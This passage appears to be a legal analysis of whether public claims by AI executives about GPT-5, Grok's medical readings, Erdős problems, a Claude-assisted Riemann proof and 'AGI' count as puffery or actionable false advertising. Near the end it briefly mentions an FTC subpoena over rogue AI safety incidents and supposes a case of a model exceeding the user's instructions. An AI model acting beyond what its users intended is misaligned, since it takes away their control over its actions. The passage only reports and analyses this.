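OpenAI would have a better argument that the remark was puffery. At the launch, it reported record results in math, coding and health, and said GPT-5 had beaten its other models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering. Those results support a claim that GPT-5 was better than earlier models. But a comparison with OpenAI's own products does not show how the model performs against people with doctorates, and the company would need that evidence if buyers took Altman literally.

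PJ Hagerty, IBM's lead AI advocate, rejected the claim that GPT-5 talks like such an expert. "It does not," he said in IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*. But IBM also sells AI, and one specialist's opinion is not evidence of what ordinary buyers understood. A competitor suing under the Lanham Act would probably need a consumer survey, because at least one reasonable reading of the GPT-5 claim is not false.

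Subscribers would have to get past OpenAI's arbitration clause and then explain what they had expected a PhD-level expert to do for them. Altman said ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, but that figure does not show how many watched the launch or paid because of it. The FTC would have fewer obstacles, though a judge could well treat the remark as a boast, as "Like an expert in your pocket" was in Sayyed. A lawyer might do better with another phrase from the launch, "the best answer, every time". "Best" is vague, but "every time" is a promise of consistency, which a tester can check by asking the same question a hundred times.

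### Musk on Grok and medical scans

On October 29, 2024, Elon Musk invited people on X to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. He called the chatbot "early stage" but wrote that "it is already quite accurate and will become extremely good". The post had 39.3 million views by the next day, according to AuntMinnie's *Elon Musk invites submission of medical images to xAI's Grok*.

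Musk chose the words and posted them on a platform he owned. The product was on sale, since Grok's users on X were subscribers (Fox, 2024). He had another commercial reason to post, because he said xAI would use the uploaded images to train Grok. Users who uploaded scans gave the company something of value, which resembles the exchange of data for services in the states' case against Meta. Georgetown Law's *Musk's Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims* described the post as advertising and warned that such claims might also break laws against practicing medicine without a license.

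Musk's phrase "extremely good" is a vague forecast, but "already quite accurate" describes the present. Doctors can measure how often scans are read correctly, and "quite" allows for some errors without making the claim meaningless. Musk cited no tests. Under the Pfizer factors, a health claim needs a lot of evidence because someone who trusts a wrong answer may put off treatment.

Some users reported successes, including one in which Grok identified breast cancer, but physicians reported serious errors. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X* (2024), Grok mistook a "textbook case" of tuberculosis for a herniated disk or spinal stenosis. French radiologist Thibaut Jacques submitted a scan of a frozen shoulder that he considered easy to recognize and found Grok's analysis "too generic", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists test Elon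 Musk's image AI tool*.

These reports do not show Grok's error rate. People tend to post striking failures and successes, not a representative sample, so Grok could have made all these mistakes and still been right most of the time. The FTC would not need to determine the error rate, because it could ask what tests xAI had before October 29. The replies that arrived on October 30 came too late to count as such tests.

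The company's best defense is that the rest of the post reads partly like a request for testers. Musk called Grok "early stage" and asked readers to say where it "needs work". A reasonable person might hesitate to rely on a product whose owner was still asking people to report its mistakes.

Musk was less cautious by January 3, 2026, when he wrote "Try it!" above a post encouraging people to upload blood tests and scans, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok* reported. In the accompanying video, he said that Grok "will give you a medical diagnosis" and that he had seen cases where it did better than doctors, according to Fortune (2026). His statement about cases may be literally true, because two such cases would be enough to support it. But in a post that urges people to try the product, its net impression may be that Grok is a reasonable substitute for a doctor.

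IBTimes UK also reports that Musk said he had "not seen it be wrong yet". If he did say this, the 2024 replies matter, because he had asked people to report errors and physicians had done so publicly under his own post. Someone suing would still have to show that he read the replies, but they would be a good place for a regulator seeking money from Musk personally to start looking for evidence of what he knew.

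This is probably the strongest consumer case among the remarks examined here, at least for a regulator. A class of subscribers would be harder to assemble, since it's impossible to tell from millions of views which viewers paid. The Food and Drug Administration might also take an interest, because it can use a company's own statements to decide whether software is intended for diagnosis and is therefore a medical device. An injured patient could use the posts to explain why someone trusted the product too much, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did with Musk's remarks about Autopilot.

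### Weil on the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 others, and that all of the problems had been open for decades.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. An earlier post had joked that GPT-5 "solved" problem 339 by discovering that somebody had solved it 20 years before. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". The list was on a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, and "open" there meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved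 the problems.

Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted it, and OpenAI walked the claim back, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Ambiguity is not much of a defense, because although "found solutions" by itself might have meant finding them in a library, "previously unsolved" rules out that meaning.

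A plaintiff would have stronger evidence of falsity for Weil's post than for any other remark in this group. The claim was specific, and mathematicians could check it within hours. OpenAI's evidence supported Sellke's wording but not Weil's. Weil posted from a personal account, but he probably had at least apparent authority because he ran the company's science work and was describing what its product had done for science. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim.

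The rest of the case is weak. OpenAI could argue that Weil was reporting a research result, not trying to sell subscriptions, although he named GPT-5, which was on sale. Few people choose a chatbot for its record on Erdős problems. A research institute might, but it would have to show that it saw the post before Weil deleted it and paid for GPT-5 because of it. Its loss would still be uncertain, because a tool that finds forgotten papers in a large literature is useful to a mathematician.

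Investors would also have difficulty proving reliance and scienter. OpenAI was private, so they could not use a market price to prove reliance. His quick deletion of the post suggests a misunderstanding. It also shortened the time in which anyone could have relied on the post, though it could not undo a purchase already made.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A year later, Anthropic could back a much bigger mathematical claim with a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after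 several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A claim can be astonishing without being puffery. "Our AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis" is an exact factual claim, even though it sounds to someone who knows mathematics like the kind of boast a court would dismiss. The evidence was public from the start, and anyone with enough computing power could run the checker instead of trusting Anthropic's tests or Alpöge's reputation. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an outside mathematician's computer checks, which confirmed the result.

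A suit over the claim about the proof would fail because that claim is true. The legal risk is in what a company might use the proof to imply about its product. Suppose an executive wrote, "The AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis can now do your accounts." A small firm would reasonably take this to mean that it could subscribe to the same model that produced the proof, and that the model's success in mathematics is evidence of its skill in accounting.

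Either assumption could be wrong. A company may never release the model that produced a famous result, and even if it does, the model may get much more computing time for that kind of problem than for processing a customer's payroll. The company would still need tests of the version it sells.

Human help also matters, because most customers don't have a specialist to direct the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Saying "Claude proved it by itself" would leave out that guidance, just as saying a product "closes your books by itself" leaves out an accountant who corrects the entries.

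A model working on a proof can also try a thousand wrong arguments and still succeed if the last one passes the checker. The bookkeeping agent has to be right every month, usually with no automatic test that catches all its mistakes. A subscriber needs to know how well the system usually works, and the proof only shows what it could do at its best.

Anthropic may also have had to consider securities law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against several AI companies, cites an amended registration statement that Anthropic submitted on November 10. If the share offering was still in progress when Alpöge released the proof on November 20, the quiet-period rules applied to remarks about the proof, even though it was correct. A plain description of the result would have been easier to defend than a forecast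 of its effect on the company's growth.

### Altman's reply to a Super Bowl advertisement

In February 2026 Anthropic released four commercials mocking ads in AI conversations, two of them for the Super Bowl. OpenAI had recently begun testing ads in a cheaper version of ChatGPT. On February 4 Altman responded with a 420-word post on X, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026). He called the commercials funny but "so clearly dishonest", then criticized Anthropic more generally.

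A reply to a competitor can be commercial speech, as Nike's replies to its critics were in *Kasky*. Both companies had products on sale, and Altman was defending one of his company's. But the post contains several kinds of statement, and the test has to be applied to each separately.

Altman's word "dishonest" is an opinion about commercials that readers could watch for themselves. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reported that he also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and that OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote that the real betrayal was control. Nobody can measure these accusations. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, called the exchange a sign of AI's "trash talk era". A judge would probably expect readers to discount insults between rivals.

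Altman came closer to a factual claim when he wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Prices can be checked, and Anthropic also offered a free version of Claude, so its lawyers could call the statement misleading. A court might still read it as a jab at Anthropic's priorities, since "expensive" and "rich" have no precise meaning. Anthropic would be the natural plaintiff under the Lanham Act, but it would have to show that customers believed the claim and chose another product because of it.

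Altman's statements about OpenAI's own plans matter more. *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic's 'funny' Super Bowl ads* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". He also said that OpenAI's most important principle for ads forbids it. The second statement depends on whether that policy existed that day, which OpenAI could prove with a dated document.

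Altman's promise about the future would become a problem if OpenAI was already planning the kind of ad he ruled out, or if it later ran such ads while letting users rely on his assurance. The possibility that OpenAI might later change its mind does not by itself make the promise false. The assurance is probably material, because users who share private problems with a chatbot have good reason to care whether advertisers can influence its replies. However, the case is weak on the facts reported in February.

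Altman's complaint suggests that OpenAI would have a stronger case against Anthropic. Anthropic's commercials were paid advertising, so OpenAI would not have to argue that they counted as marketing. It could claim that viewers thought they showed how ChatGPT's ads worked. Anthropic could answer that they were satire about AI in general, and the outcome would depend partly on how viewers understood them.

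### Brockman and Huang on AGI

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited group of organizations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI held the briefing to promote a product it was about to sell. This is much of the context the Commission found missing in the POM Wonderful interviews, where nobody knew how the executives had come to give them.

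It is harder to say whether Brockman stated a fact. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that he told reporters "I think we're there," while leaving readers to decide for themselves. Constantin says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, whereas the company's 2018 charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A model could meet only one of these definitions, and Brockman did not say he was applying either.

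Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). With so many qualifications, the remark is probably an opinion. It still implies that he honestly held that opinion and had some basis for it, but OpenAI's test results and demonstrations would be strong evidence that he did.

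Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. If he is right, Brockman's remark is easier to classify as commercial speech and harder to treat as a factual claim. The term once had a more definite use because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching AGI, but Brockman said this was no longer so. Under the old terms, investors could have taken an announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI to mean that a contractual condition was met, and they might have had good reason to rely on it.

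Experts quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed OpenAI's claim. Their disagreement would help a plaintiff only if they and OpenAI meant the same thing by AGI. They probably did not, because the term's meaning has shifted since its early use in technical papers, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

OpenAI made claims at the same launch that are more useful to a plaintiff. It said that Astra could fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages, and could lay out a printed circuit board. A tester could check the tax claim by giving the model a hundred W-2s and counting the errors. A customer whose return was wrong would do better to cite that claim than Brockman's remark about the AGI era.

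Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further than Brockman a few days later. Duprey (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* that Huang posted on X that AGI had arrived and linked the achievement to Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialized processors (GPUs), so Huang's hardware claim was specific and appears to have had support. His statement about AGI was as hard to measure as Brockman's and lacked Brockman's qualifications.

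Huang was praising a customer's product to promote his own. Someone who buys thousands of chips can test them and is unlikely to rely on a post about AGI, so a consumer or competitor case looks very weak. Investors are more plausible plaintiffs, because Nvidia is publicly listed and Huang's posts can move its share price.

The investors would have to deal with what Huang had said on an earnings call in late August. *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that he told investors AI was already doing profitable work, not working toward some future milestone of intelligence. Nvidia could cite this to argue that its business did not depend on whether anyone had reached AGI. The investors could reply that a milestone its chief executive thought worth announcing was important enough to affect the share price. They would also need to prove a falsehood,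 scienter and a loss, and the falsehood would be very difficult to prove because the term "AGI" is vague.

### Forecasts and warnings

Predictions that AGI will arrive by a certain year are even weaker as marketing claims. In a paper reported in April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that AGI could plausibly exist by 2030. The paper offered no product for sale, and "plausibly" allows that AGI may not arrive by then. Executives make similar forecasts informally in interviews. A buyer would have a case only if a company tied such a forecast to a product it was selling, as Tesla did when it sold self-driving software before its cars could drive themselves.

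Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organizations nevertheless quote the DeepMind forecast in their November 2026 complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They also quote Altman's 2015 statement that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly.

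The plaintiffs here say that the warnings are true and use them as evidence that the companies knew their systems were dangerous, whereas plaintiffs in an ordinary deception case say that an executive's remark was false. Puffery is not an obvious defense, since these plaintiffs are seeking an injunction rather than money for having believed a boast. They must still show that they lost money or property themselves, although in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a medical association's diversion of staff time as such a loss.

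Warnings can also undermine reassuring claims about products. The complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If an executive told customers that the company's agents posed no serious danger, the executive would have to explain why the company had told investors something so different.

The FTC is collecting evidence that might test other assurances. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, after confirming its inquiry into AI companies, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents. OpenAI said it would cooperate.

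Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters at the Astra briefing that the company took care to teach the model "to stay in bounds of what the user intended". She was describing OpenAI's effort without guaranteeing the result, so records showing that the company had skipped the training would prove her wrong, but an incident in which Astra exceeded its instructions would not. If she had said that Astra always stays in bounds, one such incident could prove her wrong.

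### The remarks compared

| Remark | Product on sale? | Who controlled the words? | Measurable claim? | Evidence that day | Who saw it? | Likeliest to sue | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert (August 2025) | Yes | Altman, at OpenAI's event | Partly; "PhD-level" is ambiguous | Benchmarks, but no comparison with people who have PhDs | Livestream viewers and news readers | FTC or a competitor | Weak to moderate |
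| Musk: Grok and medical images (October 2024, January 2026) | Yes, by subscription in 2024 | Musk, on his own account | Yes, especially the claim about diagnosis | No tests cited | 39.3 million views in about a day for the 2024 post | FTC or a state | Moderate; stronger for the 2026 remarks |
| Weil: ten "unsolved" Erdős problems (October 2025) | Yes | Weil, on his own account | Yes | GPT-5 had found existing solutions | X users, until he deleted it, and news readers | FTC | Strong on falsity, weak overall |
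| Alpöge: proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Claude was, though not necessarily the version used | Alpöge | Yes | A complete proof that a computer could check | Mathematicians and news readers | Nobody over the proof; buyers if a company misused it to sell a product | None over the proof |
| Altman: reply to Anthropic (February 2026) | Yes | Altman, on his own account | Partly; prices and OpenAI's ad policy | The policy, if it existed in writing | X users and news readers | Anthropic | Weak |
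| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" (September 2026) | To some organizations; subscribers within days | Brockman, at OpenAI's briefing | Not without a fixed definition | Test results and demonstrations | Reporters and their readers | FTC | Weak |
| Huang: AGI has arrived (September 2026) | Nvidia's chips were | Huang, on X | The number of chips, but not AGI | OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra | X users and investors | Investors | Very weak |
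| Google DeepMind: AGI plausible by 2030 (April 2025) | No AGI product | The company's researchers | Not until 2030 | The paper's own reasoning | Researchers and news readers | Nobody over the forecast alone | Very weak |
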